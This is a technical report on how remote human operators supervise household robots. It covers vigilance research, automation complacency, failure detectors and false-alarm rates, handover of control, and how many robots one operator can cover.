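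In a two-hour session, Mackworth's participants missed about 16% of the skips in the first half hour, 26% in the second and 28% in the last. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025), later experiments mostly show the same pattern, with performance falling steeply at first and then levelling off or declining more slowly. Cutting a four-hour watch to two hours would achieve little, since most of the loss comes in the first 30 minutes. A half-hour break after those 30 minutes fully restored performance.

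An operator may miss more because they have become worse at telling danger from normal activity, or because they now want to be surer before they act. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. It measures the first ability, called sensitivity, from the share of real signals a person reports (hits) and the share of harmless events they report by mistake (false alarms):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

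Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose that at the start of the day, an operator stops the robot in 84% of dangerous moments and 2% of harmless ones, so that d′ is about 3.0. Two hours later, the operator stops it in only 72% of dangerous moments. If false alarms have dropped to 0.7%, d′ has not changed and the operator has become more reluctant to press the button. If false alarms are still at 2%, d′ has fallen to 2.6 and the operator has become worse at telling dangerous moments from harmless ones. A manager who counts only the hits cannot tell these two cases apart. *Beyond detection rate* makes the same criticism of much vigilance research.

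Researchers disagree about how often sensitivity really falls. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the dispute. A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues covered 138 experimental conditions and found a loss of sensitivity in the great majority. Thomson and colleagues replied that many such losses are artifacts. When people make almost no false alarms at the start, that rate cannot fall further, so a growing reluctance to report signals looks like a loss of sensitivity. In their test, people picked out words for four-legged animals. The apparent loss vanished when the analysis compared those words only with similar ones, such as names of other animals. Klein and Feltmate accept that the artifact exists but think that dismissing every loss of sensitivity goes too far.

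Both sides find that people grow more reluctant to respond, so a company should plan for that first. It can let operators stop the robot without blame or paperwork, and avoid scoring them on how rarely they interrupt a chore.

### Rare dangers are easier to miss

People also miss things because those things are rare, even at the start of a shift. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for a tool among overlapping objects, a rough imitation of airport baggage screening. When half of the images contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when one image in ten contained a tool, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People stopped searching sooner when tools were rare.

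Klein and Feltmate describe an older experiment that points to the same habit. Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969) showed people a row of six disks every two seconds and asked whether one was slightly larger than the rest. The share of rows with a larger disk ranged from 2% to 36% between conditions. When larger disks were more common, people reported more of them, and also reported more that were not there. They were more willing to say yes when they expected larger disks to appear more often.

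Real dangers in a home should be much rarer than one image in a hundred. If a robot comes close to hurting someone once in 200 hours of watching, its operator sees one signal in the time Mackworth's clock would have produced 7,200. That rate is hard to test in a laboratory, so nobody knows how many such moments operators would miss, but the trend in Wolfe's numbers is discouraging. Rest will not correct the problem, because it comes from the operator's accurate expectation of an uneventful hour.

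### Operators rely on a robot that is usually right

An operator who trusts the robot may stop checking it and attend to something else. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the evidence. One of the main experiments, from 1993, used a simple flight simulator. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges, and they were supposed to catch any faults it missed. The system caught a constant share of faults for some participants, either 88% or 56%, and switched between those rates every ten minutes for the others.

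People who had the constant system noticed only about a third of the faults it missed, while those whose system kept changing noticed about four-fifths. When watching the gauges was their only job, people caught nearly all the faults. Over-reliance in this experiment therefore depended on having other work to do. Parasuraman and Manzey found over-reliance in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not remove it.

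This is a concern for companies that ask operators to label training data or answer customers' messages while the robot vacuums, because the robot's good record makes the other task seem a better use of time. Alarms can also make operators less watchful. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes an airliner that crashed on takeoff at Detroit in 1987 with its flaps set wrongly. The crew had relied on an automatic warning, which failed to sound. A robot operator who relies on alarms may likewise stop looking for problems that the alarms cannot detect.

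### Watching is not the same as understanding

An operator can watch the screen and still be slow to take over from the robot. Human-factors researchers call this out-of-the-loop performance and explain it in terms of situation awareness, which has three levels: perceiving what is present, understanding what it means, and predicting what will happen next.

Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the explanation in 1995, in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. Participants chose routes in a car navigation task, with help from an expert system, a program that reasons from stored rules. There were five levels of control:

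- The participant chose without help.
- The system recommended a route and the participant chose.
- The system chose but needed the participant's consent.
- The system went ahead unless the participant vetoed its choice.
- The system did everything.

When the expert system then failed and participants had to decide alone, those who had worked under full automation took longer than those who had worked manually. Intermediate levels of automation reduced the problem. Automation lowered participants' understanding of the situation, the second level of awareness, but not their perception of the basic facts. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing, since people who only watch a decision being made do not have to work out how the facts fit together.

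Choosing a route is slow, so the experiment doesn't show how many extra seconds an operator would need in a kitchen. It still suggests that an operator may see a toddler on the left and a robot holding a pan on the right without having worked out that the robot is about to turn left. Eye tracking could confirm that the operator looked at both, but looking was unimpaired in this experiment. A better check is to pause the video and ask the operator what the robot will do next.

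Kaber and Endsley used such pauses in a later experiment. Thirty students removed colored boxes from a screen before they reached its center, under ten levels of automation. In some trials the automation stopped for a minute at a time, leaving the student in full control. Students removed the most boxes when they did the planning and the computer helped to carry out the plan, and fewer when it also helped to devise strategies. A fuller report of this work, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), found that people recovered less well from failures when the automation had been carrying out the task. However, students let the most boxes through under full manual control.

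Automation can also hide a problem until it is too large to handle. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 over the Pacific whose autopilot compensated for a failing engine, so the pilot did not notice. When the autopilot could no longer compensate, the jet stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. Balance software could similarly hide a cord wrapped around a humanoid's ankle. The operator's screen should therefore show how much the robot is correcting its balance, along with what it is holding and where it is going next.

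The screen should also make the robot's operating mode obvious. Slides from SA Technologies, Endsley's company, list the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg, in which the crew may have entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees. An operator who believes the robot is waiting for a command when it is working by itself has made the same kind of mistake.

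### Bored drone operators and eager beginners

In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Mary Cummings and colleagues (2013) tested conditions closer to an ordinary shift. Participants spent four hours supervising a team of simulated unmanned vehicles that needed their input only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, and on average they were distracted for almost half of that time. If a home operator were distracted as often, and caught 80% of urgent dangers when paying attention but none when distracted, they would catch about 40% overall.

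The best performer in the drone study was attentive for most of the session. The second best was distracted for nearly a third of it but scored only 1% lower, because they returned to the screen at regular intervals. That strategy works when a vehicle can wait a minute for instructions, but the operator of a robot heading for a staircase has two to five seconds to respond.

*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) studied when people choose to intervene by asking 27 participants to watch a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnel systems. Everyone saw the same recorded behavior and could intervene once per tunnel system by giving the robot a new point to head for. The 11 novices intervened significantly earlier than the 11 intermediate and 5 experienced participants, who gave the robot more time to recover on its own. Novices'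 interventions did not significantly increase the area the robot covered compared with leaving it alone. Yet novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, slightly above the experienced group's 6.8.

Intervening early is a fault in a tunnel, where an unnecessary interruption wastes exploration time, but in a home it delays the robot by a few seconds. A company therefore shouldn't train new operators to wait longer. It should pay more attention to what they do after stopping the robot, because several sent it back into the kind of narrow passage that had trapped it.

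In one tunnel, the robot appeared to work normally for most of the mission, then took a long route it had already explored when a short unexplored one was available. Only a few participants noticed and corrected it. Although participants had been told to expect trouble, they still tended to look for a robot that had visibly stalled. An operator watching for stalls in a home could miss a robot that keeps moving but is wiping the counter with the wrong chemical.

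### What a home camera feed changes

The evidence comes from experiments with radar, simulated baggage screening, flight simulators, drones and tunnels. None involved a robot in a home, and a home video feed differs from all of these settings.

Some differences should make the operator's job easier. A child walking into a kitchen is much larger and more meaningful than a skipped step on a dial, and the scene changes as the robot moves from room to room. Many household dangers, such as an overflowing sink, also stay in view. Klein and Feltmate report that Donald Broadbent, reviewing the early research, concluded that detection does not decline over a watch when the signal persists until someone sees it. A finger entering a closing drawer appears for a fraction of a second, much like Mackworth's skip, but the robot's force limits have to deal with that danger anyway.

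Other differences make monitoring a home harder than Mackworth's task. His participants knew what to look for, whereas a home operator has to recognize dangers nobody listed in advance. The picture moves with the robot's head, and clutter hides things. Operators also lack the cues they would get from being in the room. Lynch identifies the same problem in *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams* for people who run uncrewed ships from shore. On balance, the laboratory miss rates are too uncertain to apply to homes, but the reasons people miss things probably carry over.

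### Headsets add fatigue and nausea

Operators who control robots through a headset face physical strain as well as boredom. *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes Fernando Flores, who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee to train humanoids. *Uno de los trabajos del futuro en China* (Parolari, 2026) reports that operators in Shenzhen wear headsets, body sensors and gloves that transmit a sense of touch while they teach robots to fold clothes and restock shelves.

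The clearest evidence on long hours in a headset comes from office work. *Quantifying the Effects of Working in VR for One Week* (Biener et al., 2022) compared a five-day week in virtual reality with a week at an ordinary desk. The 16 people who finished reported 48% more eye strain and 42% more frustration in the headset. Two others dropped out on the first day with symptoms including nausea and migraine.

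Steering a robot is likely to cause more motion sickness. People get motion sick when they see movement that the inner ear does not detect, and a seated operator sees the view sway with every step the robot takes. Network delay adds a second conflict, because the picture lags behind each turn of the operator's head. Headset designers try to keep that lag to about 20 milliseconds, but a camera on a robot across town may take ten times as long to respond. Software can reduce the problem by sending a wider picture than the operator needs and shifting it locally as the head turns.

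A simple precaution is for operators to watch on an ordinary screen and wear the headset only to steer. Putting the headset on delays a takeover by several seconds, so they need a stop button on the desk that works without the headset.

### Planning the shift

#### Shorter watches

Mackworth's results support watches of about half an hour followed by a real rest, but this schedule is hard to pay for. If the $30 an hour Tau charges covers both of the robots it usually sends, and operators rest for as long as they watch, each visit would need four paid operators, two per robot. Tau would then bring in $7.50 for each hour of an operator's time.

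Brief pauses are much cheaper. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which detection and response speed declined much less when people were interrupted for 30 seconds every five minutes. Over a three-hour visit, that adds 18 minutes, or $9 at Tau's rate. The robot would have to hold still in a safe posture during each pause, and the operator would have to look away from the screen. Longer rests could come between rooms, when the robot's hands are empty.

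#### Rotation

Moving operators between jobs spreads the dull work around, but most of the evidence for it is indirect and comes from the experiments on breaks. An operator who takes over a new home also does not know, for example, that a baby is asleep in the back bedroom or that the robot dropped a fork ten minutes ago. Swapping operators every half hour could therefore hurt their understanding more than it helps their alertness. It would be better to change the operator's task within the same home where possible, and to have both operators watch together for a minute or two when a swap is unavoidable.

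#### Alternating watching with steering

Theorists disagree about why attention fails. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* contrasts the view that watching is so demanding that it exhausts people with the view that it gives them too little stimulation. Exhaustion would call for rest and understimulation for activity, so a few minutes of easy steering is a sensible compromise.

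Direct evidence for this comes from a 1996 experiment with the same sort of flight simulator, in which Parasuraman and colleagues gave the gauge-monitoring task back to people for ten minutes mid-session. Those people then caught more of the automation's failures. Endsley and Kiris's results also suggest that an active operator will understand the scene better when something goes wrong. Tau's operators already switch between steering and watching during a visit, which makes its arrangement better than uninterrupted monitoring, whatever the company's reason for it.

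Steering takes longer than letting a competent robot work, and an operator focused on lining up a grip on a mug handle may not notice that someone has come in. Operators should steer when nobody else is in the room, or choose the next object and leave the movement to the robot.

#### Prompts and practice

A prompt can make an operator more alert, though accounts of the original evidence conflict. In one of Mackworth's conditions, people received a telephone message an hour into the watch encouraging them to try harder. Shalev reports a sharp improvement when it arrived. Klein and Feltmate agree that a call helped but say that urging people to be attentive had no effect, which would mean that the interruption itself caused the improvement. Warning people that they were entering a danger period with more signals made no difference. A manager should therefore not rely on a message such as "watch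 carefully near the stairs."

Practice with frequent dangers has better support as a way to keep operators from missing rare ones. In a 2007 follow-up to the baggage experiment, Wolfe and colleagues gave people short bursts of searching in which targets were common and feedback was immediate. This kept them more willing to report targets when they went back to searching for rare ones. A home service could show operators two minutes of recorded clips between chores, half of them containing a hazard, and give the answer after each clip. The robot must be parked during the practice, and operators will probably stop it unnecessarily more often afterwards, but the practice is worthwhile if those stops cause little disruption.

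#### A second watcher

If two operators each miss 30% of dangers, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same danger 9% of the time. But the operators share the robot's cameras, so neither can see a danger that is out of view. If 10% of dangers are out of view, and these count toward each operator's 30%, the joint miss rate rises to about 14%, even if their misses of visible dangers are independent. Adding more operators cannot bring it below 10%.

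People also rely on one another. Parasuraman and Manzey found that teams, like individuals, can defer too readily to automation. Adding a second watcher doubles the labor cost of a visit, so it makes most sense for the few minutes when a robot is on the stairs or working near a stove. That person should have a different view, such as from another camera in the room if the household allows one, and should be able to stop the robot without asking the first watcher.

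## Calling the operator and handing over control

On-call assistance spares operators the hours of watching in which nothing happens, but they connect without knowing what led to the call.

Suppose a robot is putting glasses into a cupboard. The door has swung half shut, and the robot is pressing a glass against the edge of the door. A request for help goes through eight steps before the robot is working alone again.

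| Step | Main design choice | Usual error | How the error shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | What triggers a request, and how easily | A failure triggers nothing | The resident finds the damage later |
| Alert | Whether the robot pauses before calling | Most alerts are false | Operators dismiss alerts within a second or two |
| First view | Live picture, replay or both | The screen shows the hand but not the room | The operator moves the head camera around before doing anything else |
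| Diagnosis | Yes-or-no question or open question | The operator accepts a wrong guess by the software | The fix works on the wrong problem |
| Choice of action | Answer, prepared script or steering | The operator steers when an answer would do | Long sessions for simple problems |
| Takeover | How the operator's hands map to the robot's | The arm jumps or the hand opens | Sudden movement or a dropped object in the first second |
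| Repair | How much to put right | The operator moves the glass but leaves the door half shut | The next glass hits the door |
| Return to autonomy | Who confirms, and in what state | The robot resumes an outdated plan | A second request within a minute or so |

A call to the operator can start in three ways: the robot's software sends a question, a separate detector raises an alarm, or a person notices the problem.

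### When the robot asks

KnowNo, a method introduced in *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023), lets an engineer choose how readily a robot asks for help. A robot that asks about everything is useless, but one that never asks will sometimes confidently do the wrong thing. In one of the paper's examples, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. The metal bowl could damage the microwave or start a fire.

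In KnowNo, a language model reads a description of the scene, drafts four possible next steps and rates its confidence in each. The software adds a fifth option, for a step not on the list. The ratings alone are unreliable because language models are often confident and wrong. KnowNo uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that checks the ratings against practice scenes for which people have marked the right answer. This shows how low the model's confidence in the right answer sometimes falls, and the software sets a cutoff accordingly. In a new scene, every option at or above the cutoff goes on a shortlist. The robot carries out the option if there is exactly one on the shortlist, and otherwise asks a person for help.

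The engineer chooses an acceptable error rate, ε. The software ranks the N practice scenes by confidence in the right answer, highest first, and takes its cutoff from the scene at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.

Suppose the model's confidence in the right answer in nine practice scenes was 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. For an error rate of 30%, the cutoff is the seventh value (10 × 0.7 = 7), which is 0.45. For 20% it is 0.30, and for 10% it is 0.10. The robot then receives four new requests.

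| Request | Two highest confidences | 30% error rate | 20% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe the counter | 0.93, 0.04 | Acts | Acts | Acts |
| Put the mug away | 0.80, 0.15 | Acts | Acts | Asks |
| Put the bowl in the microwave | 0.62, 0.33 | Acts | Asks | Asks |
| Bring me my cup | 0.50, 0.46 | Asks | Asks | Asks |

Cutting the error rate from 30% to 10% triples the number of questions the robot asks. Nine labeled scenes are too few to set a cutoff for an error rate below 10%, which requires at least ten. Ren and colleagues used 400, which took about an hour and a half to label for single decisions and four hours for tasks with several steps.

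A test with a mobile robot in an office kitchen had a target of 85% success. The robot chose the right step 87% of the time, compared with 62% when it could not ask for help, but it asked in 67% of the tasks. A weaker language model, tested without the robot, also met the target but asked 86% of the time. The method makes up for a weaker model by asking people for help more often, so how often a robot asks is a useful measure of how much it can do alone.

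The guarantee holds only if new scenes come from the same mix as the practice scenes, the model gets an accurate description of the objects, the robot can carry out the step it chooses, and the person answers correctly. In the kitchen, the robot could not always carry out its choices: it chose correctly in 87% of tasks but completed only 76%. The match between new scenes and practice scenes is doubtful whenever a robot enters a new home. Ren and colleagues suggest collecting practice scenes in that home with the resident's help, which would be a lot to ask if it takes several hours.

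The guarantee is also an average over all requests. A robot could meet a 10% error rate by always choosing the right towel, yet choose wrongly in most of the rare requests that involve heat. A company should therefore set a separate, stricter cutoff for dangerous chores, using only practice scenes of those chores. Even then, if the shortlist has only one option and it is wrong, the robot will carry it out without asking anybody.

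### Detectors that watch for failure

KnowNo checks the choice of a step, but a robot that correctly chooses the plastic bowl can still drop it. Many recent robots use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Several research groups have built detectors for signs that such a network, or a similar learned controller, is failing.

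The detector in *SAFE* (2025) monitors the internal activity of the neural network that controls the robot. Failing runs produce similar activity even when the tasks differ, so a small second network can learn to recognize them. In simulation, on tasks left out of its training, the detector gave a failed run a higher failure score than a successful one about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It takes less than a millisecond per step, so it can run continuously.

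Other detectors learn only from successful runs, because staging failures can damage the robot and its surroundings. In simulation, the best versions in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) averaged about 76% balanced accuracy, the mean of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs not flagged.

In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) combined two warning signs of failure in a detector called FIPER. It checks for camera images unlike those from successful runs, and for movement choices that vary widely when the controller makes the same decision several times. They tested it on three simulated tasks and two real ones, including folding a rope into a pretzel. The results varied considerably with the detector's settings.

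| FIPER setting | Failures caught | Successful runs with a false alarm | Average time of alarm, as a share of the longest allowed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signs, with a sensitive threshold | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Both signs, with a stricter threshold | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Either sign, with a fixed threshold | 93% | 57% | 20% |

An alarm 30% of the way through a run is too late if the robot dropped the glass at 10%, so later studies have compared alarms with the moment each failure began. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) found that one version of the *SAFE* detector raised its alarms late in three of four settings. In its example setting, the average lag was 27% of the run, or about half a minute in a two-minute chore. *ReAP* (2026) found that another version gave earlier warnings but caught few failures, while FIPER was more accurate but late. Both papers introduced competing detectors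 and used AI models to mark when failures began, so the exact lags are uncertain. Still, a company shouldn't assume that an alarm will arrive before the damage.

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector trained only on the part of each failed run that came before the failure. It sets limits on both false alarms and failures not caught in time, whereas earlier methods usually guaranteed a limit only on false alarms. On familiar tasks, both limits held in every test run that met the conditions for a guarantee. On unfamiliar tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40% to 86% of such runs, compared with at most 21% for rival detectors. This is a large improvement, but the guarantee is still only a rough guide for a robot in an unfamiliar home, because it may fail more than half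 the time.

These detectors also measure progress on the chore rather than danger to people, so they can register success even if the robot knocks over a toddler on its way to load the dishwasher.

### Why most alarms can be false

Consider a detector that catches 95% of failures and raises false alarms in 5% of successful runs, which is better than any of the FIPER settings above. If p is the share of runs that fail, d the share of failures the detector catches and f its false-alarm rate, then:

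share of alarms that are real = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

The table applies this to 1,000 chores. The first row uses the 44% failure rate from Figure's tests in 30 rented homes.

| Chores that fail | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | 418 | 28 | 94% |
| 10% | 95 | 45 | 68% |
| 1% | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |

If a robot fails one chore in a hundred, five out of six alarms from the same detector are false. With FIPER's most sensitive two-sign setting, about 97% would be false. For half the alarms to be real, the detector would need a false-alarm rate just under 1%. So a company that tests its alarms on an unreliable robot will get an encouraging result, but the share of false alarms will rise as the robot improves.

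False alarms take up the operator's time and make real failures easier to miss, like the rare disks in Baddeley and Colquhoun's experiment. An operator who has just dismissed five alerts may well dismiss the sixth after a glance. Managers can check for this by mixing recorded failures in with the alerts and counting how many the operators dismiss.

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) calculated when acting on an alarm is worthwhile. They saved the state of a simulated robot at many points during 1,562 runs, then replayed it from those points with different responses. When the response was to stop and restart the task, acting on alarms was worthwhile only if false alarms occurred in no more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs, even with an ideal detector that spotted every failure immediately. Above that rate, the losses from unnecessary restarts outweighed the savings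 from early stops.

A home service can tolerate more false alarms than the *RESCUE* calculation suggests. The calculation counts time and restarts, and every failure in it was a timeout, whereas a failure in a home may break a glass or hurt someone. A false alarm may also take an operator only ten seconds to check. The *RESCUE* result is a good reason to have an alarm pause the robot and call an operator, and to restart the chore only if the operator sees that it has failed.

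### Failures that trigger nothing

In a silent failure, the robot neither asks a question nor raises an alarm. In examples from *SAFE*, the controller missed its grasp and then went through the placing movement with an empty hand, although the detector caught these cases. A robot can also repeat the same failed movement indefinitely. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two signals partly because one is better at catching endless retries and the other is more accurate overall.

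Checking the result of each step would catch many of these errors. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* proposes four checks: whether the robot accepted the command, whether the movement ended, whether it had the intended physical effect, and whether the result is what the user wanted. The software should also keep past events separate from present facts. A record that the robot grasped a cup does not mean the cup is still in its hand.

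A company can estimate how often robots fail without calling the operator only by reviewing runs in which the robot made no call. If reviewers choose 300 of these runs at random and find no failures, they can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate among such runs is below 1%.

### When a person notices

A person can notice problems that no detector covers. *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from July 2026 in which two people supervise twelve robots at the Shanghai AI Laboratory. One, the floor operator, watches the robots in person and presses a key on a portable keyboard when one needs help. The system then sends that robot's camera feed to the other, the teleoperator, who stays in one place with a virtual-reality headset. The floor operator also puts objects back in position for the next attempt.

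A learned predictor can also call the teleoperator. It trains on what the robot's cameras showed when the floor operator pressed the key, with ordinary moments for comparison, so it learns to recognize when that operator would expect a robot to fail.

Splitting the work between a teleoperator and a floor operator makes sense because the two jobs require different skills. Training a good teleoperator can take weeks or months, and walking between robots would waste that person's time. The floor operator learns where each controller tends to fail by watching it for long periods. But the team built HELP to collect training data and evaluated it for that purpose. The robots reached success rates of 80% to 95% on four tasks and worked 1.7 to 4.2 times as fast as before. The experiments did not test whether the floor operator could prevent injuries.

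Nobody in a home has a floor operator's experience as well as the same ability to see and reach the robot. A resident can pull a jammed plate out of the rack, but doesn't know which of the robot's small hesitations usually come before a dropped glass. A late call is also more dangerous in a kitchen, where someone may burn a hand, than in the laboratory, where the robot usually just needs another attempt.

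Jiang and colleagues concluded from their tunnel experiment that remote supervisors need both help that a robot requests and help that a person decides to give. Homes can copy part of this arrangement if the resident's pause button also calls an operator.

### What the operator sees first

The robot should pause before it calls. In the cupboard example, it should stop pushing but keep its grip on the glass. If it keeps working while it waits, the operator connects to a scene that is still changing, and the glass may already be broken.

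The operator's first screen should replay the last few seconds next to a live wide view of the room. The replay shows how the robot got where it is, which is hard to tell from a live picture of a stationary robot. The wide view is needed because an operator who sees only a close-up of a glass may back the robot into a child. In *Understanding Whole-Body Robot Teleoperation Strategies Under Diverse Task Objectives and Constraints* (Lin, Chen and Huang, 2026), a study of home-care tasks, the operator's display included a small map of nearby obstacles that turned red when one came within 10 cm.

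The alert can also suggest a cause. Podolinsky and colleagues built a detector that predicts which of ten kinds of failure is coming, such as a failed grasp or a failed placement. The label could save the operator several seconds, but a wrong one could make them look at the gripper when the problem is the door. The screen should show the picture first and present the label as a guess.

Even with a good screen, an operator needs time to regain situation awareness. As a rough assumption, an operator might need 2 seconds to connect, 3 to read the alert, 5 to watch the replay and 5 to look around. The first command would then come after 15 seconds, at least ten times the 1.0 to 1.5 seconds allowed earlier for someone already watching. The delay would be longer if every operator were busy.

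A fifteen-second wait for an operator is short enough for an overflowing sink, but too long for a robot about to reach a staircase. Under on-call assistance, the robot's own safety system therefore has to handle staircases, hot stoves and any other hazard that develops too quickly for the operator to respond.

A company can replace the assumed 15 seconds with a measurement by connecting operators to recorded incidents and timing how long they take to state correctly what the robot is holding, who is nearby and what the robot was about to do.

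### A correct question and a wrong answer

The operator may also misunderstand the scene. The clearest documented case comes from road traffic, where Waymo's driverless cars can ask a remote worker for advice. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes the incident, which took place in Austin, Texas, on the morning of January 12, 2026.

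A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance a prompt asking, "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed the bus. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, but nobody crashed.

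The car had detected the situation, stopped safely and sent the agent a clear, relevant question. The agent had the authority to keep it stopped. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause or said why the agent answered as they did. A poor picture, haste or the sight of other cars driving past could each explain the answer, but these are guesses.

The case was also part of a wider problem with Waymo's software, and the company recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to update it. In November 2026, Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that regulators were examining whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing it. One operator's mistake therefore cannot account for all the incidents, and better answers from remote staff might not have prevented the others.

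KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the operator answers correctly. If a robot asks for help in 67% of its tasks and the operator gets 5% of the answers wrong, its success rate could fall by about 3 percentage points. That average drop is tolerable when the robot is handling towels, but a wrong answer about whether a burner is off could start a fire.

The two possible mistakes also differ in how much harm they can do. If the agent had wrongly answered "Yes", the car would have waited a little longer. A home service can therefore make it easier to keep the robot stopped than to release it. Before a robot moves near a stove, for example, the operator might have to mark the burner on a close-up image and choose between "on", "off" and "can't tell". If the robot's heat sensor reading contradicts the answer, the robot should stay where it is and ask a second person. It should also keep checking after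 it starts to move.

### Choosing how much to intervene

Once the operator understands the problem, they can answer a question, run a prepared script or steer the arm. If a smaller intervention solves the problem, it is usually quicker and avoids the risks of a takeover.

In the *RESCUE* experiments, 14 of 66 failed runs with one controller had a point from which the controller still had a reasonable chance of succeeding by carrying on. The number rose to 34 with a short recovery script that froze the arm, released anything it was holding and backed away before the controller tried again. In some other test conditions, however, the script made success less likely. Such a script would also be a bad choice for a robot holding a glass above a tile floor, because it would drop the glass.

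The other 32 runs had no such point under either response. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues did not include a human operator, so a person might have rescued some of those runs. But some calls will come too late to complete the chore, and the operator's job is then to leave the robot and the room in a safe state.

### Taking hold of the arm

When the operator takes over, their hands are rarely in the same position as the robot's. The operator may have both controllers in their lap while the robot holds a glass at shoulder height. If the software copies the controller's absolute position, the robot will start lowering the glass toward lap height as soon as control begins. Even at a moderate 0.5 meters per second, a glass 20 cm above a shelf would hit it in 0.4 seconds, before the operator could react.

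The usual solution is to copy changes in position instead. In Lin and colleagues' system, the operator activates each arm with a grip button. When the operator resumes after a pause, the software takes the controller's current position as its new starting point. If the operator then moves their hand 5 cm to the left, the robot's hand moves 5 cm to the left from where it was. An operator who runs out of room can pause the arm, move their hand to a comfortable position and start again, much as people lift a computer mouse at the edge of a desk.

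In the control program that Lin and colleagues published, the robot's hand closes while the operator holds the trigger and opens when they don't. This works when the operator has been in control from the start, as in their study. But if someone took over a robot that was already holding a glass and pressed the grip button but not the trigger, the hand would open. The software should keep the hand closed until the new operator has squeezed the trigger to match it, and only then let them release the object.

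Commands sent before the takeover can also interfere. A learned controller often sends the arm a batch of movements in advance, so the robot may still have half a second of old instructions waiting when the operator takes over. Zhai and colleagues delete the waiting movements as soon as a takeover signal arrives. The robot then stays on standby until data from the headset is flowing, so the controller and the operator never move the arm at the same time.

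Operators can still be confused about who is in control. They may put down the controllers, thinking the robot has resumed, when it is still waiting for input. Or they may let go briefly to read a message, and the robot starts moving again. The second error is more dangerous, so letting go should only pause the robot, and returning control should take a separate, deliberate action. The display in the home-care study showed whether each arm was active or paused.

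In a home, more people may try to take control of the robot. For example, a NEO owner using the phone app might try to steer at the same time as a 1X employee. The software should let only one person steer at a time, but a stop command from anyone in the home should override all other commands. Residents also need to know who is moving the robot, because they may speak to it or step close, assuming it is following its usual routine. A colored light on the robot's chest could show who is in control.

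### Repairing the problem and returning control

In the cupboard example, the operator moves the glass away from the door, sets it on the counter and opens the door fully. If the door keeps swinging shut, the next glass will hit it too, even if the operator manually controls the robot to put this one away. The operator may need to ask the resident to wedge the door open, or cancel the chore.

Before returning control, the operator should put the robot in a position from which it normally starts a step, preferably with empty hands and nobody within reach. The software then has to check the scene again and make a new plan, because the operator has changed things the old plan relied on. For example, the robot may no longer be holding a glass, or a door may no longer be half open. If the robot resumes the old plan, it may close its fingers on nothing and carry on without signalling that it has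 failed.

The operator should stay connected until the robot has completed the step that failed. If putting away a glass adds 20 seconds to the call, that still takes less operator time than a second call, in which another operator would have to spend 15 seconds working out what the first one did. A second request from the same robot within a few minutes should go to the same operator if possible, and the robot should be barred from retrying the step until someone has found the cause.

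## Setting the number of robots per operator

The number of robots each operator can handle depends on how often the robots need help, how long each call takes and what can go wrong while a robot waits. An operator may be moving a glass away from a cupboard door in one home when a robot in another home stops and requests help. Hiring one operator for every robot avoids this conflict, but the company then pays people to sit idle between calls. If each operator covers several robots, some robots will have to wait.

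### The most robots one operator could keep working

In the early 2000s, Dan Olsen, Michael Goodrich and Jacob Crandall, robotics researchers at Brigham Young University, worked out an upper limit on the number of robots per operator, known as fan-out. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot works acceptably without human attention, and interaction time, which is how long an operator needs to get it working acceptably again.

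Suppose a robot works alone for 18 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of help. During those 18 minutes, the operator can give nine other robots 2 minutes each. Including the first robot, that makes ten:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1 = 18 / 2 + 1 = 10

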